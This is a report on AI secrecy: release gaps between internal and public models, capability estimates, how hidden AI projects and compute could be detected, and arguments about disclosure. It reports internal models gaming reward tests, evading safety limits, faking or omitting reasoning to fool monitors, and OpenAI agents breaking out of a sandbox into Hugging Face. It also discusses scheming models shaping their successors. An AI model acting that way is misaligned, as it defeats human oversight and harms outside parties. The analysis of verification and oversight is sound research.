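Many Americans assume that their government hides things. In a 2019 Gallup poll, 68% said the government knew more about UFOs than it was telling them. Such answers may express general distrust more than a belief about a particular secret. In a 2016 Chapman University survey, about a third of respondents thought the government was concealing what it knew about "the North Dakota crash", an event the researchers had made up.

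Trust in AI companies is also low. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Pew questioned the public in August 2024, two years before the reports about powerful unreleased models. The survey question wasn't about concealment, so the result can't show how many people think companies are hiding something.

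People can distrust those who keep secrets and still overrate the secrets. For example, someone who doubts an AI company's honesty may also assume that its hidden model is extraordinary.

### Where the evidence agrees

All three kinds of research suggest that much of the harm from secrecy falls on people who had no part in the decision to keep the secret. Inventors missed ideas they could have built on, and software users ran programs with flaws that someone else knew about. Wikipedia readers may have avoided subjects they were entitled to read about. The effects could also outlast the secret. Follow-on invention was still lower five years after publication, and the Wikipedia readers in Penney's study did not quickly return.

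None of these studies measures the effect of a deep secret that is still being kept, because the researchers needed a lifted order, a reported flaw or a public disclosure. The studies also leave out most of the benefits of secrecy. Gross could show that wartime secrets stayed out of print, but not how many lives that saved, and no count of rediscovered flaws includes the attacks that an agency prevented by keeping a flaw secret. The results can therefore show that secrecy does harm, but not whether a particular secret's benefits outweighed that harm.

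## The gap between AI companies' internal and public models

AI companies sometimes publish when their staff began using a model. Outsiders can therefore partly measure a technological lead while it still exists, whereas historians of codebreaking had to wait decades for such dates.

### How long companies have kept models internal

By most accounts, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It did not announce the model until it released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. Some people had already used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft had built it into its Bing chatbot in February.

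Anthropic has given more exact dates for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and write exploits for them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs of the model's strength worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

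On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two configurations (Anthropic, 2026). Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. The public therefore waited 105 days after the first internal use of Mythos Preview for a model of the same class, and still did not get all of its abilities.

Anthropic still releases its best model in two forms, one public and one restricted. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports almost equal scores for the current pair on a test of scientific research, with 74.6% for the public version and 75.3% for the restricted one. So outside cybersecurity and biology, the public gets nearly the full strength of that model. These scores don't show whether Anthropic is using an even better model internally.

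OpenAI has kept its best mathematical model internal for longer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI called the model behind the proof "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its newest public model, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize* (2026).

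In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the same model, organized into 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI was working to release the model but had given no date. Mills still described it as unreleased on 24 November, 77 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI had disclosed other gaps while they still existed. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that the company did not plan to release the model for months. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* described an internal model's attempts at ten research problems.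 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an early version of Astra about a month before Astra's public release.

| Model | First known internal use | Public release | Release gap | Did the company disclose the gap while it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | No |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | By July 2025 | No date given at the time | Unknown | Yes |
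| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Partners on 7 April; a public model of the same class on 9 June | 42 days to partners, 105 to the public | Not for the first 42 days, then yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | By about 1 August 2026 | Early September 2026 | At least a month | Yes, for about the last month |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By 8 September 2026 | None by 24 November | At least 77 days | Yes, from 8 September |

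Three of the five starting dates are the latest possible ones, because OpenAI revealed the models when it had a result to announce and did not say how long staff had been using them. The table would also leave out a company that kept a model to itself and never published anything the model produced.

### What a gap in time is worth in capability

A gap of 105 days could mean a slightly better model or a much better one. To compare them, analysts need a common scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one number per model. Its method, item response theory, also has a long history in the marking of school exams. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test depends on the difference between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

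score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is a model's capability, D is a test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.2 (a figure invented for illustration), a model 4 points above the difficulty should score 69%, and one 8 points above it should score 83%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results at once, so two models' capabilities can be compared even if they took mostly different tests.

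In a table published by Epoch AI, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores about 158. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. At that pace, the best score rises about 4 points in 105 days, or half the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

This conversion works only if the internal model is on the trend, and Mythos Preview was not. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which includes private tests, so its numbers are not directly comparable with Epoch's. By that measure, the company's rate of progress rose by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analyst places the bend in the trend line. The range is wide partly because few tests are hard enough to measure a model this capable well.

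Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the trend line for its earlier models, which had gained about 13.6 points a year. The company's best public model in early April was Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Two months of progress at the earlier rate would add about 2.3 points, so Mythos Preview was roughly 8 points better than Opus 4.6. The estimate from the release gap is only about half that.

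The jump was larger still in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. It estimated that the version given to partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. Someone who knew only that Anthropic had been using its new model for six weeks would have badly underestimated its ability to exploit flaws in other people's software.

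### How fast a lead decays

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone with enough hardware to run. Comparing these open-weight models with closed ones helps estimate how quickly outsiders catch up. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview three and a half months before the public got a comparable model. If open-weight developers took the usual four months to match that public model, Anthropic's lead over them would be seven or eight months.

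The four-month average may be too low, however. Epoch also put the average gap at 8 points, which would take more than six months to close at 15 points a year. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about that many points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both averages could be right if closed models improved unusually fast in early 2026, but then the lag might be longer when progress is slower.

The four-month figure can also be used in the formula that combines leaks with rediscovery. If outsiders take four months on average to catch up, the rediscovery hazard, r, is about 3 a year, fifteen times the illustrative 0.2 used earlier. If that hazard is constant, a lead has a 50% chance of lasting about 2.8 months and a 5% chance of lasting a year. Leaks add little to this hazard. Even at the higher of Grimes's two leak rates, about 12,000 people would have to know the secret for leaks to threaten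 the lead as much as rivals' progress does.

A constant hazard only roughly describes rivals who improve fairly steadily. It also applies equally to released and unreleased models, although rivals can distil only models they can access. An unreleased model may therefore keep its lead for longer than four months.

Other large companies can match an internal model faster. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, was very close in cybersecurity ability to an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If that version resembled the one Anthropic's staff received on 24 February, the public could buy an equivalent from a competitor within about two months. But by then Anthropic had a much stronger version, so it kept a lead over what the public could use.

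### What employees told Axios

Mills also reported in Axios that, according to her sources, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their newest internal models. Her sources said these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

The sources blamed this partly on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. Stronger models find more ways to cheat on the tests, including some that get around safety limits. Researchers also used to monitor models by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering. The most advanced internal models now sometimes omit this reasoning or give a false version that satisfies the human monitors.

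Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared executives would put profit first.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither said how far ahead the internal models were.

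The sources were anonymous, and employees who worry about their company's products have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who don't. Insiders can also overrate a new model. In the first weeks after Mythos Preview became available to staff, some claimed that it had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. Only one of the 18 employees it surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher.

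The warnings about control have some outside support. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke out of their closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models, so withholding the models from the public did not protect outsiders from them.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how prime numbers are distributed. He did not say in the announcement which version of Claude he had used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Later reports identified it as an internal version.

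Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code for the proof-checking software Lean. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independently written programs had checked it.

A computer can confirm that a proof is valid even if it proves the wrong statement or relies on an extra assumption, so the reviewers also checked for both problems. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

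Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December, the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certificate covers the original hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said that nobody fully understands the proof yet.

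The proof is very probably correct, and an internal version of Claude did much of the work. But Alpöge had guided the model for about six weeks. To measure the gap, someone would have to give a public model the same guidance and computing power.

### The case that the gap is small

Computing power may explain some of the apparent difference between internal and public models. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, far more than an ordinary customer could run. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that human mathematicians had also been close to a solution.

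OpenAI's later results answer part of this objection, if they hold up. The company said nearly every one of the 722 manuscripts came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of its most expensive chatbot service. But it did not publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating the single-agent claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

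Companies can also make a model look stronger by reporting only its successes. When OpenAI announced ten results from Astra, Willison (2026) noted that the company said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, but did not say how many failed attempts it had spent as much on. In October, OpenAI did disclose that it had given the newer model roughly 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups of results answers one of them, about one problem in eleven led to a result the company judged worth publishing.

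Public models can also do research mathematics. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that Meta said its public model, Muse Spark, had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. Solving five problems with human co-authors is a much weaker result than solving several hundred mostly alone, but it means that the public also has access to this kind of work.

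In cybersecurity, sceptics have pointed to weaker models that could already find flaws. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked software tool, reported that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Companies in Project Glasswing found many more flaws than before, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use, so they may have found more because they searched more.

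Epoch AI partly agreed with the sceptics. It concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mainly by better judging which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms. However, it found that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting flaws, and several of the tests on which rivals had seemed equal were too easy to reveal a difference.

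The companies also benefit from publicity. Alpöge found his proof late on 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it, because the company was about to go public. He published it the week the company went public. He later apologised for joking that the work had filled 250,000 pages, a figure that Mint reported as fact. An advisory group of mathematicians set up by OpenAI urged companies not to use such results as marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

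Customers may also not get the version of a model that produced an impressive internal result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, found that the released version of OpenAI's o3 performed worse than a preview it had tested earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*. This could be a reason to discount previews, but it also means that a company can release a model under a familiar name and keep a better version to itself.

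The sceptics' objections are strongest against claims about finding software flaws and about how much an unreleased model did alone. They don't explain away the Riemann proof or Mythos Preview's scores for exploiting flaws. The public evidence therefore supports a gap of months in some fields, but not any particular figure for the models that Mills's sources described.

### Whether future models will stay internal

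*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) records why researchers disagree about whether companies will release models that can do AI research. Half of those with a clear view expected companies to keep these models secret, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

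The most common argument for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing the model would help competitors. Ten participants said that research has to share limited computing power with customers, and one guessed that $100,000 of computing might do the work of researchers whose salaries total $1 million. Six mentioned the risk that outsiders would misuse or copy the model.

Money was also the main argument for release. Ten participants thought companies would need the revenue or have to impress investors, and a startup founder pointed out that the leading companies have to raise billions of dollars a year. Seven expected governments to step in if companies kept such models to themselves. Some thought leaks and the industry's habit of boasting would reveal the capabilities anyway.

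Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before Anthropic tried selling a limited version of a model to the public and the full version to vetted organisations. That arrangement brings in revenue while keeping some abilities restricted. It protects a competitive advantage less than full secrecy does, because rivals can still use the limited version, so a company that cares most about its lead might still prefer secrecy.

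### Shallow or deep

The present gap is a shallow secret, meaning that outsiders know it exists but don't know all the details. OpenAI has announced that it has a better model than the ones it sells, and anyone can read its manuscripts. Mathematicians know that the company is withholding details and have criticised it for doing so.

For six weeks in early 2026, Mythos Preview was closer to a deep secret. People outside Anthropic could assume that the company was working on a new model, but they had little reason to suspect a seven-month jump in the ability to exploit software. Anthropic's most recent risk report had covered nothing stronger than Opus 4.6. But Anthropic let government bodies and research groups test the model before announcing it, which made the secret shallower by Pozen's measures because these testers had different loyalties from the company's staff.

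A shallow secret can contain deeper ones. Outsiders know that OpenAI's mathematical model exists, but they may not suspect a particular ability that it has in some other field. As of early December 2026, the public did not know:

- when staff at OpenAI first used the mathematical model, or what the company calls it;
- which version of Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, and how it compares with the versions on sale;
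- how either company's best internal model scores on the ECI or on tests of cybersecurity;
- how many employees can use these models, and how much of the work on the next models they do.

Companies could publish when they first used a model without revealing how it works or helping anyone copy it. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview, though only after announcing the model.

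## Whether an entire AI project could be hidden

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept models secret for weeks or months, but the public knew that both companies existed and were training models. An entire frontier project would be harder to hide, because it needs tens of thousands of chips, a lot of electricity, and people to run it.

A group could try to hide an entire AI project by putting its chips in a data centre that outsiders don't know about, or by using a known data centre and concealing what it trains there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems for anyone checking whether countries obey a treaty on AI. Much of the research on detection is written with such treaties in mind, so it often assumes that a well-funded government is hiding the project.

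Researchers often use a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips as their example of a frontier project, but that is no longer especially large. xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis has 200,000 chips, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### Counting the chips

Chips are the easiest part of an AI project to track, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

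Koopmanschap and Barten start from a count by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they use as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That figure is a judgement, but a tenth of it would be enough for the 100,000-chip project.

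Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings.

Governments could do better by demanding sales records from chipmakers. The AI Futures Project, which wrote a scenario for an American–Chinese agreement on AI, estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If that share applied to today's 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would remain hidden.

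The group also estimated how much AI computing capacity China could divert if it started a year before such an agreement. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That median is higher than 300,000 because the scenario assumes far more chips will exist by then. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

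Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, despite American export rules. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

But smuggled chips may end up in a publicly known building. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays a Bloomberg report that local authorities in western China had approved sites for data centers that would use chips whose sale to China was restricted. The public learned of the planned data centers even though it was unclear how the companies would get the chips.

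### Electricity, heat and buildings

An H100 uses about 700 watts, and the equipment around it nearly doubles that. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s use about 130 MW in total, roughly as much as 120,000 American homes.

Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, and the cooling equipment is the best clue in overhead images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and typically needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, although the chips fit in a fairly small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of cooler as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

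The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of what each method can detect, with sizes in H100-equivalents.

| Method | If nobody hides the site | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works at 10,000 and above, fails at 1,000 | May work at 100,000, fails at 10,000 |
| Photographs from aircraft | Works at 10,000 and above, may work at 1,000 | May work at 100,000, fails at 10,000 |
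| Electricity records | Works at 100,000, may work at 10,000 and 1,000, fails at 100 | May work at 100,000, fails at 10,000 |

The satellite threshold comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer. His image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Electricity records are less clear evidence of an AI project because the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily around the clock.

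Active concealment weakens every detection method. For example, an owner could generate electricity on site to stay out of the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that they studied concealment only briefly. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones Koopmanschap and Barten assessed.

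A data centre is also easier to recognise in a photograph than to find. The Federation of American Scientists found satellite images useful for following construction at a known site, but poorly suited to discovering new ones. Photographs have revealed discrepancies at two sites whose locations were already known. In April 2025, a developer announced that the steel structures of a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates were complete, but pictures from that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had permission for 15.

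According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI maps American data centres from public sources but says it will miss some obscure sites. It also says that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power.

### Staff and silent researchers

A hidden project also has to employ people who keep quiet. Under the leak formula, a secret shared by 500 people would have about a 31% chance of being exposed within three years at the higher of Grimes's two rates, and less than a 1% chance at the lower.

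A rival could look for a hidden AI project by checking whether many experts had changed jobs or stopped publishing. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. In 1942, Flerov guessed that the West was working on an atomic bomb after noticing that its physicists had stopped publishing on fission. A lack of publications is probably a weaker clue today for researchers at AI companies, who already keep much of their best work secret. It would mean more if a whole group of university researchers suddenly stopped publishing.

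Early research leaves almost no physical trace. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nobody could find every set of eight chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project needs more chips to learn which ones to keep.

Clues from staff may disappear if AI systems take over most of the research. A hidden project would then need fewer experts, leaving fewer people who might talk or whose absence colleagues might notice.

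### Under the sea and under the ground

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered whether a state could hide computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips in the sea. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander has capsules off Hainan. The hidden cluster would need 150 to 200 MW and perhaps 75 to 100 capsules, each drawing more power than any that outsiders have confirmed was operating. A submarine cable could supply the electricity, and the sea would carry away the heat.

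Repairs would be the main difficulty with hiding the chips in a sealed capsule on the seabed. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a connector or cleaning a cable, which they couldn't do inside the capsule. The owner could install a lot of spare equipment, but the project would be slower and much more expensive.

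Once the capsules were running, they would be hard to find. Even a gentle current of 0.17 metres per second could limit surface warming to 0.3°C, which is within the sea's normal variation. An underwater microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to pick up the hum of the electrical equipment. Getting that close would usually mean entering the country's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms make a similar sound.

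Outsiders would have a better chance of noticing the construction. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a cluster would need. Satellites can track these ships, and repair visits would give outsiders more chances to spot the site.

Teague and colleagues think a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier. Technicians could reach the chips, and the owner could pass off the digging as mining or the deliveries as normal business. Sensors can pick up vibrations from underground cooling equipment, but only if someone places them near a site they already suspect. The owner could also dampen the vibrations.

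The AI Futures scenario includes a secret Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric dam, close to electricity and cooling water. According to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, the scenario's writers argue that the project would probably fail despite these advantages.

### Many small sites

A state could also divide the training among small data centres. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, making it too small for satellites to detect reliably. Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centres, although it had its own fast connections between them. Even if splitting up the work added 30% to the cost, a determined government could afford it.

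More sites also mean more chances of getting caught. If each of the 20 had an independent 5% chance of discovery (an invented figure), outsiders would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. But finding one site would reveal only 5,000 chips, and the owner could claim it was an ordinary data centre.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for suspicious buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, while the world has hundreds or thousands of medium and large data centres, and they use most of their electricity for purposes other than AI.

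### Hiding the use of a known site

A company that already owns a huge data centre can avoid most of these problems. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, with a capacity of about 946 MW. A run on 100,000 H100s would need 130 MW, about 14% of that capacity.

Satellite images would not reveal such a run, because the buildings and cooling equipment would look the same whether the chips were training a secret model or answering customers' questions. Estimates of a site's total power use are also too rough to reveal it. Epoch AI estimated from the cooling equipment at the first Colossus site that the site used between 200 and 500 MW. That 300 MW range is more than twice the power the whole secret run would use.

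An exact electricity meter reading would show how hard a data centre's chips are working, but not what they are working on. Epoch AI told readers of its data that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much.

Inspectors could check how a known site is used by accounting for its chips' time. A site running 700,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days would use 63 million chip-days, and a secret run on 100,000 of those chips for the whole period would take 9 million. If the operator can prove what the chips did for 60 million chip-days, the remaining 3 million are too few for the secret run. If it can account for only 50 million, the remaining 13 million would be enough.

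The operator would also have to prove that its records are true. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device that captures the data entering and leaving a cluster so that inspectors can check it later. Baker and colleagues also propose building security features into chips and using sensors to measure the chips' power use.

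Most of this equipment isn't ready. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) think governments could verify what runs in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Governments would have to install special hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted.

People could provide evidence sooner. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff, but success would depend on how many people knew about the hidden run and how loyal they were. Inspectors with a legal right of entry could also work on site full time, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978.

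Outsiders might also detect a hidden model through its effects. They learned what OpenAI's unreleased agents could do after the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A company that used a secret model only to improve its public products would leave a subtler clue, such as a jump in performance that its known research could not explain. A government that used one to read other countries' messages might leave no clue.

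### Who might try

A company could hide an AI project most easily by running it at a data centre that is already publicly known. It would already have the chips and buildings, and it wouldn't normally publish what each part of the data centre is doing. But its staff would know about the project, and if it rented the chips, the cloud provider would know how many it was using.

A government could run a hidden project inside a company, using a small team with security clearances and part of the company's computing capacity. This would probably leave the fewest traces, since it would need no new site and no unusual order for chips. Crypto AG worked in a similar way, with an ordinary business that provided cover for its secret owners.

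A separate state programme would need its own chips and experts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that even an American national project would depend on chips made in Taiwan and on foreign suppliers whose parts could contain hidden weaknesses. A very large programme would also be hard to hide. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that the United States could assemble computing power equivalent to about 27 million H100 chips. At the H100's efficiency, this would draw about 35,000 MW, or 37 times the capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre, though newer chips would need less.

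Most public evidence about government-run frontier AI consists of proposals and forecasts. In *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts gave a median probability of 34% that a project led by the US government would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. Scher treats a secret state project as a hypothetical threat that inspectors should prepare for.

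Government officials tested Mythos Preview before its announcement, but they depended on its private developer, Anthropic, for access. This suggests that governments had no equal model of their own. The evidence is weak, though, because an agency with a secret model would also have had reason to test a competitor's.

### If training becomes cheaper

Each year, chips do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt as the year before, according to Scher and Thiergart. At that rate, a run that needs 130 MW today would need less than 10 MW in about five and a half years. If better methods also cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year (an invented figure), the same drop would take about 20 months. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable well before chip tracking or the monitoring of known sites does.

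Training that needs less compute would make a project easier to hide, but wouldn't necessarily help it keep a lead. By the time a group could use a hidden 10 MW site to train a model as good as today's best, other developers would probably have better ones. To stay ahead with so few chips, the group would need a method nobody else had found.

A treaty that stopped open development could change this, because even a slow secret project might then eventually pull ahead. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, so pulling ahead might take a long time.

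## Arguments for and against disclosing an AI lead

Outsiders can't rule out a hidden AI project or see what a company is training in a known data centre, so they largely depend on developers to tell them who is ahead. A developer with a lead can announce that a capability exists, release the model that has it, or publish the method behind it. Developers can do any of these without the others, though people often argue about openness as if they were one decision. OpenAI announced its mathematics model without releasing it, while Microsoft let people use GPT-4 in Bing without telling them what it was. Researchers can also publish a training method and keep the model they trained with it private.

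### Why secrecy might be dangerous

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

He begins with the premise that a company has a good chance of building AGI before 2030. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collects forecasts from the heads of AI companies, which range from 2026 to 2030, and from independent experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, which range from 2028 to 2043. Company heads have a commercial reason to give early dates. However, the argument would still work for a weaker model that gave its owner a large advantage.

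The next premise is that the company will keep the model secret for months. In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected the gap to grow, since executives would worry about public anger, faster rivals and a government shutdown. The release gaps of 105 days for Mythos Preview and about seven months for GPT-4 fall within his range. So far, though, companies have announced their models more readily than he feared, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their mathematical results.

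He then argues that only a few dozen people would check whether the secret model was safe, and that a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of those people's warnings to take seriously. He expects even selfish executives to tell the president. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might close it down, but one who already supported it would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor. More people would then know the secret, but few of them would have reason to object.

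Kokotajlo concludes that secrecy would make a catastrophic error more likely. An AI model that has learned the wrong goals may try to hide this from its developers, which would make the problem harder to find than an ordinary software fault. A small team in a hurry could easily miss it. Outsiders can catch errors that a closed team misses, as they did with the published remote-viewing experiments.

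Even if the model did what its developers wanted, the developers would have great power over everyone else. Kokotajlo used to think the answer was for well-meaning people to build AGI first. He now believes they too would be tempted to abuse that power, for instance to avoid a trial for risks they had taken earlier.

Kokotajlo proposes a compromise. Companies would publish their internal models' test results and their reasons for thinking the models safe, and would let employees criticise those reasons in public. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models, while keeping the weights away from terrorists. He claims this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. If a company had 40 safety staff, 10,000 outsiders would be 250 times as many. If each outsider spent a twentieth of their working time on the problem, the gain would be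 about twelvefold, close to the bottom of his range.

### How a hidden lead could grow

Stix and colleagues, most of them from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explain how an AI lead could grow in secret. Skilled researchers are among an AI company's scarcest resources. A company whose internal model can do some of their work will build its next model faster, and that model will speed up the work again. Selling the model would help competitors do the same, so the company has more and more reason to keep it to itself.

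The company could also hand this work to a model that secretly pursues its own goals, which the report calls "scheming". Such a model might influence how its successors are trained, or replace some of the researchers who were supposed to detect scheming.

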